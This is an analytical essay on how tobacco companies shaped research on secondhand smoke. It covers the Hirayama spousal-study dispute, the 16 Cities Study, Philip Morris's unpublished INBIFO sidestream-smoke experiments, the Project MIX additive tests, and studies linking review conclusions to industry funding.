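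In *Japanese spousal study* (2005), Lee stood by his conclusions. He argued that the cotinine test separated smokers from non-smokers, because 90 per cent of the women who said they smoked had cotinine above his cutoff, compared with 9 per cent of the other women. He agreed that the test was poor at detecting exposure to other people's smoke, but said he had not used it for that. A smoker could fall below the cutoff, he added, if she had not smoked recently. He said he had never seen the second-phase data, and that they would not have helped him because the women who wore the monitors had all said they did not smoke. He also said he had cut a table on lifestyle after one journal rejected the paper.

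Lee seems to have the stronger argument about the urine test. He is also right about the effect of random errors in the women's reports. Yano had claimed that they would make Hirayama's result too low. Errors about the husband's smoking would do that, but errors about the wife's own smoking can raise the result, as they do in the invented example.

But Lee's conclusion about Hirayama's study went well beyond his evidence. The women in Lee's sample lived in two cities and had an average age of 41 in 1991. Hirayama's were 40 or older in 1965, and many belonged to farming families, so how often Lee's women hid their smoking is weak evidence about how often Hirayama's did. Lee's paper also left out most of what the project had found about confounding, one of the two questions it was meant to answer. Yano had sent Proctor the results on both questions, but only those on hidden smoking reached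 Lee. This is selective publication, the release of some results and not others depending on what they show, and it could have happened even if Lee honestly analysed everything he had.

Later evidence supports Hirayama's main finding, though with a smaller risk. Akiba and Kinjo cite a pooled analysis of nine Japanese studies, including Hirayama's, that put the risk of lung cancer from secondhand smoke at 1.28 times the normal risk, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 1.48. Hirayama's doubling applied only to the wives of heavy smokers, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In 1986, *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply* estimated an increase of 20 to 50 per cent and pointed out that Lee and his co-authors had calculated about 30 per cent from all the studies published by then. Lee disputed how much of the increase was real. Yano cites several later studies that found too few hidden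 smokers to explain the increase, while Lee cites two others that found high rates of misreporting among Asian women.

### Measuring smoke in sixteen cities

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, also relied on studies of spouses because it had little evidence about smoke at work. It estimated lung cancer risk from studies of non-smokers married to smokers, then assumed that people breathed at least as much smoke at work as at home. The companies had commissioned the Japanese study to challenge the risk estimates, and the 16 Cities Study was aimed at the assumption about smoke at work.

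*The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, by Richard Barnes, Katharine Hammond and Stanton Glantz, traces the study to a plan that the Tobacco Institute's executive committee approved in April 1991. That August, the Institute's staff and a Covington and Burling lawyer recommended research to "discourage adoption of a smoking ban" and encourage a ventilation standard instead. One proposed project would develop data "demonstrating" that exposure in typical workplaces was too low to be a significant risk.

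In mid-1992 Michael Ogden, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, proposed a national survey to the Center. The Center's directors approved $1.2 million for it in February 1993 as a "directed" project, so the scientific advisers did not review it. The money went to three contractors. R.J. Reynolds received $360,000 for equipment, fieldwork and laboratory analysis. Bellomy Research, a marketing firm that R.J. Reynolds often used, received $480,000 to recruit volunteers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, received $350,000 to check the quality of the data, interpret them and report the results. Roger Jenkins, an analytical chemist at Oak Ridge, became the lead author.

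The method was better than anything earlier researchers had used on this scale. Each non-smoking volunteer wore one small air pump at work and another for the rest of the 24 hours. The laboratory measured nicotine and seven other markers of tobacco smoke in the air samples. Volunteers also wrote down how many cigarettes people smoked within 100 feet of them each hour, and gave saliva so the laboratory could confirm they were non-smokers.

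The researchers wanted equal numbers of people in four groups: those with smoking at home and at work, only at home, only at work, and in neither place. But after twelve cities, 57 per cent of the volunteers had smoking in neither place, and only 11 per cent had smoking in both. Jenkins complained to the Center in December 1993 that this limited how far anyone could generalise from the results. The Center paid another $440,000 for four more cities, which brought the total to 1,564 people.

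OSHA proposed extensive restrictions on workplace smoking in April 1994. Jenkins finished a report on the first twelve cities in August, just in time for the Center to submit it as a comment, and he testified at the public hearing in January 1995. A team of scientists chosen by the Center then recommended changes to how he presented the data, and he made all of them in his later comments to OSHA. In the 1996 paper, he and his co-authors reported that exposure was two to four times higher in homes with smoking than in workplaces with smoking. They estimated average workers' exposure at 30 to 60 per cent of what OSHA had assumed.

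### What the averages concealed

Barnes, Hammond and Glantz accepted the measurements for the sake of argument but disputed how Jenkins had grouped them. Jenkins's study counted a workplace as a "smoking workplace" even if it allowed smoking only in a designated area, and even if the volunteer saw nobody smoke there all day.

Suppose ten volunteers work in "smoking workplaces". Six have employers who confine smoking to a separate room, and the other four sit among colleagues who smoke at their desks.

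| Workplace (invented figures) | Volunteers | Smoke breathed at work, in units a day |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking only in a separate room | 6 | 1 |
| Smoking anywhere | 4 | 11 |
| All "smoking workplaces" together | 10 | 5 (average) |

If people who live with smokers breathe 10 units a day at home, a researcher could truthfully report that homes expose people to twice as much smoke as smoking workplaces do. But the four people in unrestricted offices breathe more smoke at work than people who live with smokers breathe at home. The workplace average is low mainly because most of the employers had already restricted smoking, the policy the study was supposed to help regulators judge.

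The real data had the same pattern. In the figures Jenkins gave OSHA, more than 68 per cent of the "smoking workplaces" limited smoking to designated areas. The median nicotine level was 0.088 micrograms per cubic metre of air in those workplaces and 0.575, six and a half times as high, in those without limits. Using a more detailed breakdown that Jenkins published in 1999, Barnes and his co-authors put the share of smoking workplaces with limits at 53 per cent. By their count, only 10 per cent of all the volunteers worked where people could smoke anywhere. Jenkins had included the separate figures in his written submissions without drawing attention to them, and the 1996 paper did not distinguish the two kinds of workplace.

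They also thought that comparing homes with workplaces was the wrong way to judge a workplace rule. OSHA had no power over homes, so it needed to know how much of a person's daily smoke exposure the rule would remove. In the invented example, someone who breathes 10 units of smoke at home and 5 at work gets most of her exposure at home, but a workplace ban would still remove a third of the total. For a colleague with a smoke-free home, the ban would remove all of it.

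Barnes, Hammond and Glantz compared people with similar homes and different workplaces. Among volunteers who lived with smokers, those who also worked around smoking had about twice the total exposure of those who did not. Among volunteers with smoke-free homes, those who worked around smoking had more than ten times the exposure. People exposed only at work breathed half as much smoke over the day as people exposed only at home, mostly because they spent eight hours at work and sixteen elsewhere.

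Jenkins did not give OSHA the volunteers' counts of cigarettes smoked near them at work. When a lawyer for health organisations asked why, Jenkins said he doubted the value of self-reported observations. In 1997 consultants working for the Center found that the counts correlated with the level of smoke in the air, and in 1999 Jenkins co-authored a paper that used them.

### Jenkins's reply

Jenkins (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, accused his critics of selecting their evidence, mainly about disclosure. He wrote that he had explained R.J. Reynolds's role to OSHA in more than a thousand words of formal testimony, and that the 1996 paper had a paragraph on what each institution did and acknowledged the Center's funding. He had also shown OSHA the effect of smoking restrictions at an expert workshop in September 1997, which Hammond had attended. A Florida judge had barred him from relying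 on the study in a lawsuit by flight attendants because of R.J. Reynolds's extensive involvement, but an Indiana judge had rejected a motion against him less than six months later. The database had been public since at least 2000, so anyone who disliked his analysis could do another.

Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007) replied in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke* that Jenkins had not disputed their main findings about how the study began or how he had grouped the workplaces. They had complained that his papers did not make clear how far the company had conceived and controlled the work, and that OSHA learned much of this only through long cross-examination. They said they had never accused him of hiding the industry's money. They also said the Indiana ruling concerned the procedure for announcing expert testimony before a trial, not the quality of the study. They added that they had analysed the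 public database, but that the published tables were enough to make their case.

The critics' case is weaker on concealment than on authorship. Readers of the 1996 paper could learn who had paid for the study and who had done the laboratory work. The critics also did not answer Jenkins's point about the 1997 workshop, although the workshop took place more than two years after the hearing. But a 1997 company memo supports them on authorship. In it, Charles Green of R.J. Reynolds, who sat on the Center's board, wrote that Ogden and his colleagues "were not granted their rightful recognition as coauthors" because of some sponsors' political beliefs.

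The measurements held up in the dispute. Although R.J. Reynolds collected and analysed the samples, the company's strongest critics used the results to argue for smoke-free workplaces. They could do so because Jenkins had published enough detail for others to regroup the volunteers. A reader who looked only for fraud or faulty equipment would have missed the flaw in the conclusion.

### "Sound science"

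In the 1990s the companies also tried to change the standards that regulators and courts used to judge research. Philip Morris hired public relations firms to help form The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which was meant to look like a grassroots body of scientists and policymakers, according to UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy undermine unwelcome research* (2001). In Europe the company promoted "Good Epidemiology Practices", standards that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association had first proposed.

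One criterion the industry promoted was that regulators should disregard any study in which exposure did not at least double the risk. *The Science for Profit Model* (2021) points out that the relative risks for secondhand smoke are about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, so no accurate study of either could have passed. Small relative risks do call for caution, because a modest bias can produce one, as the example of the hidden smokers shows. Researchers usually respond by looking for the bias and checking whether different kinds of study agree. A fixed threshold excludes evidence of a small risk however good that evidence becomes, even if millions of people face the risk. People now have similar arguments about how much evidence regulators should need before making a rule on AI.

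The tobacco industry began its campaign against a large European study of secondhand smoke years before the study was published, according to Ong and Glantz in *Public Health Classics* (2000). The study, published by the International Agency for Research on Cancer in 1998, found that the risk of lung cancer was 16 per cent higher among non-smokers married to smokers and 17 per cent higher among those exposed at work.

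Philip Morris also sought a legal right to other researchers' data. *Legislating "sound science"* (Baba, Cook and colleagues, 2005) describes how the company worked with other industries in the late 1990s to promote laws on data access and data quality, and helped draft them. The company wanted to obtain confidential research data and reanalyse them by standards that industry had written. The US Congress passed two such measures. The first, a two-sentence amendment to a budget law for 1999, introduced by Senator Richard Shelby, opened "all data produced" by federally funded scientists to public requests. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science Advocacy and Scientific Due Process* reports that industry supporters saw it as a way to challenge the studies behind costly regulations, while scientists feared the extra paperwork. The second, the Data Quality Act, required federal agencies to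 set up procedures to ensure the quality of the scientific information they issue and to answer complaints about it. Its author, the lobbyist Jim Tozzi, later said there was "no doubt that we were funded by industry", according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *Learning to love the Data Quality Act*.

Sharing data and checking results are good practices in principle, but requests for them can also delay regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency revised its 1992 assessment of secondhand smoke in response to valid criticisms from the tobacco industry. Bero thinks the revisions improved the report, but that the volume of the industry's comments probably delayed it. A company can gain from requesting more data or another study, whatever the results, because it can keep selling its product in the meantime. OSHA withdrew its proposed rule in 2001, seven years after publishing it, although the dates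 alone do not show how much the 16 Cities Study contributed.

The new standards were also one-sided. UCSF's *Unprecedented industry backed laws limit public safety study shows* (2005) notes that the data quality law covers government-sponsored research but not company-funded research. Health researchers therefore could not use it to challenge the industry's own studies. No law gave outsiders a right to the second half of the Japanese data. Yano could reanalyse them because he had kept his own copy.

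## Philip Morris's Cologne laboratory: what was published and what was not

During the 1980s, no outsider could reanalyse Philip Morris's experiments on secondhand smoke, because hardly anyone knew the company was running them. They took place in Cologne at the Institut für Industrielle und Biologische Forschung (INBIFO), a laboratory Philip Morris bought after it came up for sale in 1970. Many of INBIFO's internal reports survive, so researchers can now compare the results its scientists published with those they sent only to the company.

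### A laboratory at arm's length

In 1968 Helmut Wakeham, a Philip Morris vice-president, argued that the company needed its own biological research so that other people's findings would not surprise it. The next year he proposed a laboratory in the United States that would test smoke on animals. "We must know more about our products than anyone else," he wrote. The chairman, Joseph Cullman, had "serious reservations", but he agreed that contract research in Europe would be "relatively lacking in risk". Wakeham then recommended INBIFO, the Cologne laboratory, for "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country", and the company bought it through a Swiss subsidiary. *The whole truth and nothing but the truth?* (Diethelm, Rielle and McKee, 2005) recounts these events from the company's internal files.

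The 1969 proposal is better evidence of what Wakeham wanted from Cologne than his memo of December 1970, and it suggests that he wanted accurate results for the company's private use. Diethelm and colleagues think the memo helps to explain his aims there. In it, he wrote that the company was interested in evidence "which we believe denies the allegation that cigaret smoking causes disease", though he doubted that anyone could produce it. But the memo's title refers to the best programme for the Council for Tobacco Research, so we may learn little from it about INBIFO.

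From 1972 Philip Morris dealt with the laboratory through Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish scientist who was a professor in Gothenburg for most of the following decades. The company chose the studies. Rylander summarised the results and passed them to Thomas Osdene at Philip Morris. The company's Swiss subsidiary paid Rylander as its consultant. From the 1980s he received $150,000 a year in fees and other compensation, according to *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society*.

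In 1977 a senior executive reprimanded a researcher in Switzerland for suggesting in a letter that samples go straight to Cologne. He wrote that the company had "gone to great pains to eliminate any written contact with INBIFO", the Cologne laboratory, and told the researcher to retrieve every copy of the letter. An undated note in Osdene's handwriting contains a request to send important documents to his home, where he would "act on them & destroy". Ian Uydess, a former employee, said in 1996 that hardly anyone at Philip Morris had known anything about the laboratory.

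The secrecy was useful in court. In 1980 a senior Philip Morris scientist described what companies argued when the heirs of dead smokers sued: "We within the industry are ignorant of any relationship between smoking and disease." By the scientist's account, the companies also claimed to do no biological work in their laboratories. That claim was easier to maintain if researchers in Germany did the work and nobody in Virginia wrote to them.

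Diethelm and Rielle, two of the paper's three authors, had a personal stake in the story because Rylander had sued them for libel over a 2001 press statement about his conduct and his links with the industry. McKee, the third author, appeared as a witness in the case. In December 2003 a Geneva court found that the statements were true.

### Smoke from the burning tip

Sidestream smoke rises from the tip of a cigarette between puffs, while the smoker draws mainstream smoke through the cigarette. About 85 per cent of secondhand smoke is sidestream smoke, so INBIFO's experiments were directly relevant to the arguments about Hirayama's study and workplace smoking. Schick and Glantz (2005), in *Philip Morris toxicological experiments with fresh sidestream smoke*, found at least 115 INBIFO studies of sidestream smoke from 1981 to 1989, of which 67 were basic research and 48 were simple product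 tests. Diethelm and colleagues counted more than 800 reports from the same years, presumably because one study could produce several.

The first experiment began in November 1981. Researchers put male rats head first into tubes and passed smoke over their heads for seven hours a day for 21 days. One group breathed mainstream smoke. Two groups breathed sidestream smoke, one from a cigarette that a machine puffed and the other from a cigarette that burned by itself. All three groups breathed the same concentration of particulate (the solid and liquid particles commonly called tar), 170 micrograms per litre of air.

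| What the rats breathed | Deaths, including dying rats that staff killed | Final weight compared with starting weight | Body temperature after a day's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air | 0 | 150% | 37°C |
| Mainstream smoke | 1 of 20 | 130% | 36°C |
| Sidestream smoke, puffed cigarette | 11 of 20 | 80% | 32°C |
| Sidestream smoke, free-burning cigarette | 12 of 20 | 80% | 32°C |

Every rat in the sidestream groups had severe damage to the lining of the nose, while a few in the mainstream group had slight damage. In January 1982 Rylander wrote to Osdene that the extent of one kind of damage "has never been seen before".

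In four more 21-day experiments at the laboratory, sidestream smoke killed rats at about the same rate as mainstream smoke that contained more than three times as much particulate. In an 80-week experiment, researchers painted tar on the skin of mice, as Wynder's group had done in 1953, and judged sidestream tar to be two to six times as potent as mainstream tar in causing tumours. They also tested their guess that ammonia made sidestream smoke so irritating. The strongest smoke killed 12 of 20 rats, but ammonia alone killed none, even at several times the level in the smoke. By 1986 they had found that the gases in sidestream smoke damaged the airways more than the particles did.

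From 1985 the researchers looked for a dose low enough to be harmless, but they did not find one. In a 90-day experiment, even 2 micrograms of particulate per litre caused abnormal growth in the lining of the nose and the vocal cords. The damage was worse and more common after 90 days than after 21.

Even the lowest of these doses was about three times the highest average level that Schick and Glantz cite for public places where people smoke, and the dose in the 1981 experiment was about 250 times that level. Schick and Glantz calculated a safe limit for people by dividing the lowest dose by 1,000, following a Californian guideline that allows for differences between species, differences between people and the failure to find a harmless dose. Their limit is therefore a cautious convention, not something INBIFO measured. The finding that sidestream smoke is about four times as toxic per gram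 does not mean that non-smokers face a greater risk than smokers, who breathe much more smoke.

### What reached the journals

INBIFO's scientists seem to have published nothing on sidestream smoke until 1994, and Schick and Glantz say that the comparisons with mainstream smoke were never published. Companies seldom publish routine product tests, which could explain why some of the work was not published, but this is a weaker explanation for experiments that the company's own consultant thought had produced something new. An internal paper from about 1989 noted that, apart from one brief presentation to an industry committee, "no one knows anything about our SS work, particularly within PM".

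The laboratory did publish on other subjects. Diethelm and colleagues counted 53 papers from 1972 to 1989, but only eight had titles that mentioned tobacco, cigarettes, nicotine or lung cancer, although nearly all the laboratory's work was for Philip Morris and its Swiss subsidiary. From 1990 to 1998, 48 of 76 titles mentioned one of these subjects. They connect the change with advice from the law firm Shook, Hardy and Bacon in 1990 that American courts could demand INBIFO's documents. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but titles are a rough guide to a paper's subject, and growing public interest in secondhand smoke may also have contributed.

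Several of the published papers were useful to the company. Some questioned whether cotinine was a reliable measure of exposure to smoke, an issue on which Lee and Yano later disagreed. Another reported an association between green tea and lung cancer. The laboratory could also try an experiment privately before the industry paid someone else to do it. In the 1989 paper, the company's scientists wrote that they had recommended that the German cigarette manufacturers' association support one outside experiment because their own work had let them predict its result.

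By the later 1990s some sidestream studies were being published. Haussmann, Anskeit and colleagues (1998) exposed rats for 90 days to fresh sidestream smoke or to smoke that had aged for an hour and a half in a room containing typical home or office materials. Ageing reduced the particulate and nicotine in the air. Schick and Glantz (2005), in a conference abstract, compared such papers with the industry's unpublished tests on bacteria, which measured how readily smoke caused mutations. At equal carbon monoxide levels, fresh smoke caused more mutations than aged smoke, because particles settle while carbon monoxide stays in the air. But a gram of old particles caused as many mutations as a gram of new ones, and the industry did not publish that finding. Readers of the published work could easily have concluded that the particles became less dangerous as they aged.

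The published and unpublished inhalation experiments also differed in their results. A 1994 paper reported slight changes in two places near the vocal cords in fewer than a fifth of the rats. In an earlier, unpublished study, the same scientists had examined many more places and found damage in most of the animals. Another published study reported that the effects of sidestream smoke did not become more severe with longer exposure, whereas the 90-day experiment found that they did. Differences in method may account for some of these discrepancies. In 1997 a senior Philip Morris executive asked two colleagues to make sure that INBIFO's studies of secondhand smoke were submitted to peer-reviewed journals, and listed some as critically important. But *In vivo experiments with sidestream cigarette smoke at Philip Morris Co*, by Schick and Glantz, reported that most of the data from at least 36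 animal experiments between 1981 and 2000 were still available only in the tobacco archives.

### What an outsider could have known

Toxicologists in the 1980s had some evidence that secondhand smoke was harmful. Hirayama's study had appeared in 1981, and the chemistry of sidestream smoke suggested that it was more toxic than mainstream smoke. In 1990 an independent group published an experiment in which sidestream tar caused tumours in about four times as many mice as mainstream tar did, consistent with INBIFO's findings from several years earlier. But nobody outside the company had comparable inhalation experiments, and the finding about the gases did not appear in the open literature until 1997, eleven years after INBIFO made it.

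The unpublished experiments would have helped answer the main objections to Hirayama's study, which were that some wives might have concealed their own smoking and that diet might explain their cancers. In a rat experiment, researchers control both smoke exposure and diet. Exposing rats to heavy smoke for a few weeks could not have proved that wives developed lung cancer from their husbands' cigarettes, but the results would have made it more plausible. Philip Morris did not give them to OSHA during the hearings on workplace smoking or to the Environmental Protection Agency for its assessment of the risk.

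Outsiders also could not easily tell whose laboratory INBIFO was. In 1993 Roger Walk, a former research director there, was building contacts at a research institute in Bangkok. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* (MacKenzie and Collin, 2008) quotes his report that the institute's main coordinator knew about the link with Philip Morris "but probably not ... the other scientists". A scientist who did not know about the link would have had no particular reason to find it strange that INBIFO published little on tobacco. Publication review inside AI companies creates a similar difficulty, because outsiders see only the papers that a company releases.

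### Project MIX

In the 1990s Philip Morris expected governments to start regulating tobacco additives such as sugars, cocoa and menthol. In August 1997 it began planning Project MIX, a series of tests on 333 additives, and this time it published the results. Wertz, Kyriss and colleagues (2011), in *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered*, traced the project through about 500 internal documents and reanalysed the published figures.

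The company made a control cigarette from tobacco alone and six test cigarettes. It divided the additives into overlapping groups of 177 and 277, plus a small group that was mostly menthol. For each group it made one cigarette with roughly the commercial amount of additives and another with one and a half to three times as much, but both menthol cigarettes held as much menthol as would fit. It removed some tobacco so that every cigarette weighed the same. Its European laboratories then measured 51 constituents of the smoke, tested the smoke on bacteria and cells, and exposed rats to it for 90 days.

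Four papers published together in *Food and Chemical Toxicology* in January 2002 concluded that the additives "did not add to the toxicity of smoke". Edward Carmines, who led the project, told colleagues that publication had been "an inside job", because the journal's editor knew them. The editor had sat on the Council for Tobacco Research's scientific board and had done contract research for Philip Morris. Wertz and colleagues also found that eleven members of the journal's international editorial board had industry connections, some much closer than others.

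### Dividing by the smoke

The original plan, from January 1998, was to report the amount of each toxin per cigarette. About a month later an INBIFO scientist told Philip Morris that the test cigarettes gave off 10 per cent more particulate than the control and 20 per cent more acrolein, an irritant gas. He added that the acrolein difference was not relevant once he allowed for the extra particulate. In October the laboratory changed the plan "at the request of the client" and reported toxins per milligram of particulate instead.

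Some invented figures show why this matters.

| Invented figures | Without additives | With additives | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particulate per cigarette | 10 mg | 12 mg | up 20% |
| Toxin A per cigarette | 100 µg | 120 µg | up 20% |
| Toxin A per mg of particulate | 10 µg | 10 µg | none |
| Toxin B per cigarette | 100 µg | 110 µg | up 10% |
| Toxin B per mg of particulate | 10 µg | 9.2 µg | down 8% |

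Someone who smokes the whole cigarette takes in 20 per cent more of toxin A, but the ratio of toxin A to particulate does not change. For toxin B the ratio falls, even though the smoker takes in more of it. The comparison also leaves out the extra particulate, which is itself harmful.

All six real test cigarettes produced 13 to 28 per cent more particulate than the control. Wertz and colleagues recalculated the results per cigarette and per milligram of nicotine, then counted the larger changes in total across the three groups of additives.

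| How the results are expressed | Rises of 20% or more | Falls of more than 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Per mg of particulate | 7 | 24 |
| Per cigarette | 18 | 12 |
| Per mg of nicotine | 23 | 9 |

With the additives, the toxins that increased per cigarette included arsenic, cadmium, lead and formaldehyde. Some other toxins decreased no matter how Wertz and colleagues expressed the results.

Vleeming, Schenk and Opperhuizen (2004), in *Letter to the editor*, objected that dividing by particulate was misleading and proposed dividing by the weight of tobacco, which makes the increases even larger. Philip Morris's researchers said they used particulate for consistency with their animal and cell experiments, and because people choose cigarettes for their tar and taste. Wertz and colleagues replied that people smoke to get a certain amount of nicotine, not tar. The company does not appear to have published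 an answer to their 2011 paper.

The argument from consistency has some force, because the laboratories had diluted the smoke so that all the rats breathed the same amount of particulate, and they could reasonably describe the chemistry in the same terms. But the experiment then tests whether the additives make a gram of smoke more toxic, when a smoker or a regulator wants to know about the whole cigarette. The company also chose the new measure after seeing that the additives increased the particulate, which makes the choice harder to defend.

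As with the 16 Cities Study, critics could redo the analysis because the company had published enough of its data, including a table of results per cigarette in one of the papers. Wertz and colleagues thought the laboratory work was sound and the measurements probably unbiased, but they also found some selective publication. The charts that the discussion relied on left out 19 of the 51 constituents, including several cancer-causing compounds that had increased. INBIFO had also measured ammonia, which can make smoke easier to inhale and nicotine easier to absorb. Internal reports showed significantly more of it in some test cigarettes and less in the menthol ones, but the published paper omitted these results.

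### Nine rats in a group

The rat experiments illustrate design bias, in which choices made before anyone collects data make one result more likely. Most groups had nine rats. Results from small groups vary more by chance, so a statistical test can reliably detect only large differences. With nine rats per group, a difference has to be about 2.4 times as large as with 50. Philip Morris knew how to run a bigger study. When it compared secondhand smoke with diesel exhaust, it exposed 99 rats of each sex per group for two years.

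The company reported 26 statistically significant changes in the rats and dismissed them as minor and without a clear pattern. Wertz and colleagues used the published averages and spreads to redo the analysis as if each group had contained 50 rats, and found 194 significant changes. They concluded that a larger study would have revealed many toxic effects.

That conclusion is too strong. Averages from nine rats vary a lot by chance, and treating them as averages from 50 makes chance differences look like real effects. In a simple comparison of two groups with no true difference between them, this method would find a "significant" one about 40 per cent of the time, instead of the usual 5 per cent. Wertz and colleagues used a stricter test that allows for multiple comparisons, which would lower the rate but leave it well above 5 per cent. The figure of 194 therefore does not show that the additives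 were harmful. Philip Morris's experiment was also too small to show that they were harmless, and only a larger one could settle the question.

British American Tobacco published a similar project in 2004. The company tested 482 additives, using ten rats per group for 90 days, and also played down the differences it found. Because the project had the same weakness, its agreement adds little evidence. European Union rules later required companies to report on 15 priority additives. An independent panel found significant limitations in the methods of those reports too, according to *Review of industry reports on EU priority tobacco additives part B*.

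In 2001, Philip Morris cited the Project MIX papers, which had not yet been published, in support of menthol and other additives. In 2011, an advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health, mainly because menthol affects how many people start smoking and how many quit. Project MIX had not studied these effects, so it could not have answered the committee's question even if it had been done perfectly.

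### Documents from Japan

Philip Morris International, which sells Philip Morris's brands outside the United States, split from the American business in 2008. It now promotes IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it, and says it conducts "transparent science". *Keep it a secret* (Braznell, Laurence and colleagues, 2024) examines 24 documents from 2012 to 2020 that a former employee of the company's Japanese affiliate released.

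Between 2017 and 2019 the affiliate paid for a study by Kyoto University academics of how people in Japan give up smoking. The money went through CMIC, a contract research company, and the academics seem to have had no direct contract with Philip Morris. Emails show that everyone involved knew where the money came from, and that the affiliate's staff suggested changes to the study plan. CMIC reported in November 2018 that its work was complete, but Braznell and colleagues could find no publication from the study. Two of the academics later published a paper on heated tobacco that declared earlier funding from CMIC but did not mention Philip Morris.

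The affiliate also paid a consultancy, FTI-Innovations, 3 million yen (about £20,000) a month from 2014 to 2019. The consultancy, headed by a University of Tokyo professor, introduced the company to influential doctors and scientists, organised academic events and advised on research. In June 2019 an employee complained to the affiliate's president that the consultancy's director had urged staff "to keep it a secret", and that colleagues had not told the legal department about the project. An internal investigation found no breach of company policy.

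Braznell and colleagues conclude that these activities mirror the industry's past practices. They are right about the use of intermediaries, since the Swiss subsidiary and Rylander had once served a similar purpose. But they were likely to find resemblances, because they sorted the documents using a list of strategies that researchers had compiled largely from the tobacco industry's history, and the list is broad enough to include giving "scientific support" to a clinical trial. The documents also contain no results from the Kyoto study, so we cannot tell from them whether anyone suppressed an unwelcome finding or whether the study went unpublished for one of the many ordinary reasons that academic studies do.

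Some things have changed since Osdene had documents sent to his home. Philip Morris International now registers clinical trials of IQOS, publishes many of them under its own name and submits them to regulators. Critics can examine these trials, and an earlier review by Braznell and other colleagues judged all of the company's trials of heated tobacco to be at high risk of bias. Payments through third parties are still difficult to see from outside. The Kyoto academics' later paper named CMIC in its declaration, but readers would have needed the leaked emails to connect CMIC with a tobacco company.

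## Reviews of secondhand smoke: how conclusions followed funding

Health researchers can also look for a sponsor's influence without internal documents. They collect the published papers on a question, record what each concluded and whether its authors had ties to a company, and compare the two. If papers by authors with ties favour the company more often, the association is called a funding effect. For tobacco, the best-known measurement comes from review articles on secondhand smoke, which summarise other people's studies.

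### The industry's symposia

Doctors and officials often read a review instead of the dozens of studies behind it, and the tobacco industry helped publish many reviews through scientific meetings. Bero and her colleagues found published reports of 11 symposia on secondhand smoke between 1965 and 1993. Tobacco companies or their affiliates had sponsored six, two without explicit acknowledgement, and none of the 11 used peer review. The researchers compared the symposium articles with a random sample of journal articles about secondhand smoke.

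| | Symposium articles | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed other people's studies | 41% | 10% |
| Agreed with the industry's position | 46% | 20% |
| Disclosed their source of funding | 22% | 60% |
| Had authors with tobacco industry ties | 35% | 6% |

Six of the symposium reports came out as special issues of medical journals, so a reader could easily mistake their contents for ordinary journal articles. The industry cited them in its comments on government risk assessments.

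### Counting the conclusions

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, tested several possible reasons why reviews disagreed. They searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings for reviews published in English from 1980 to 1995, and found 106 that assessed whether secondhand smoke was associated with one or more health problems.

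Two trained assessors scored the quality of each review using a written protocol. They did not know who had written the reviews or what Barnes and Bero expected to find. The assessors and one of the researchers also classified each review's conclusion. Barnes and Bero counted an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if he or she was known to have received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored. This definition covers both a long-term consultant and someone who spoke once at a company's symposium.

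| Authors' ties | Concluded "not harmful" | Concluded "harmful" | Total | Share concluding "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry | 29 | 2 | 31 | 94% |
| None known | 10 | 65 | 75 | 13% |
| All reviews | 39 | 67 | 106 | 37% |

Of the reviews by affiliated authors, 29 concluded "not harmful" and 2 did not, so the odds of that conclusion were 14.5. Of the other reviews, 10 did and 65 did not, so the odds were about 0.15. The odds ratio is therefore about 94. Barnes and Bero reported 88.4 after adjusting for each review's quality, peer-review status, topic and year.

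People have often misreported these numbers. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) says that affiliated authors wrote 31 of the 39 "not harmful" reviews, but 31 is the total number of reviews they wrote. The next sentence of the article gives the correct figure of 29. The article also reports the odds ratio as "88 times more likely", although 94 per cent is only about seven times 13 per cent. An odds ratio is much larger than a ratio of probabilities when the outcome is common, as it was here. Bero's later chapter makes a similar mistake with the comparison reversed, stating that "not harmful" reviews were about 90 times more likely to have industry funding. In the table, 74 per cent of "not harmful" reviews had affiliated authors, about 25 times the 3 per cent for "harmful" reviews.

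A sevenfold difference is still very large, but the exact odds ratio is imprecise because it depends heavily on the two affiliated reviews that found harm. If three affiliated reviews had found harm, the crude odds ratio would have been 61, and if only one had, it would have been 195. Barnes and Bero's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 16.4 to 476.5, and even the lower end is a strong association.

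### What adjusting for quality rules out

Poor-quality work does not seem to explain why the industry's reviewers reached the wrong answer. Barnes and Bero tested this with a regression that, in effect, compares affiliated and unaffiliated authors whose reviews had the same quality score, peer review status, topic and year. The odds ratio hardly changed after this adjustment, whereas it would have dropped much closer to 1 if low quality explained the industry's conclusions.

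That is good evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, but it does not show that the affiliated reviews were as sound as the others. A quality score covers only what its designers thought to check. Suppose a reviewer dismisses every study that found harm, on the grounds that the wives might have hidden their smoking, but accepts every study that found no harm without raising the same doubt. That reviewer could still describe the methods clearly, cite all the right papers and get a respectable score.

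The data are also too imprecise to establish whether a review's quality affected its conclusion. The odds ratio for quality was 1.5, with an interval from less than 0.1 to 67.5, so better reviews might have been far more likely to find harm, or far less likely. One reason may be that the reviews differed too little in quality. Very few were systematic, according to BMJ, and three quarters did not disclose who had funded them.

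Medical researchers have since found the same problem on a larger scale. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. They did as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). However, their conclusions matched their own results less often. Lundh and colleagues inferred that sponsored studies have some bias that the standard checks miss.

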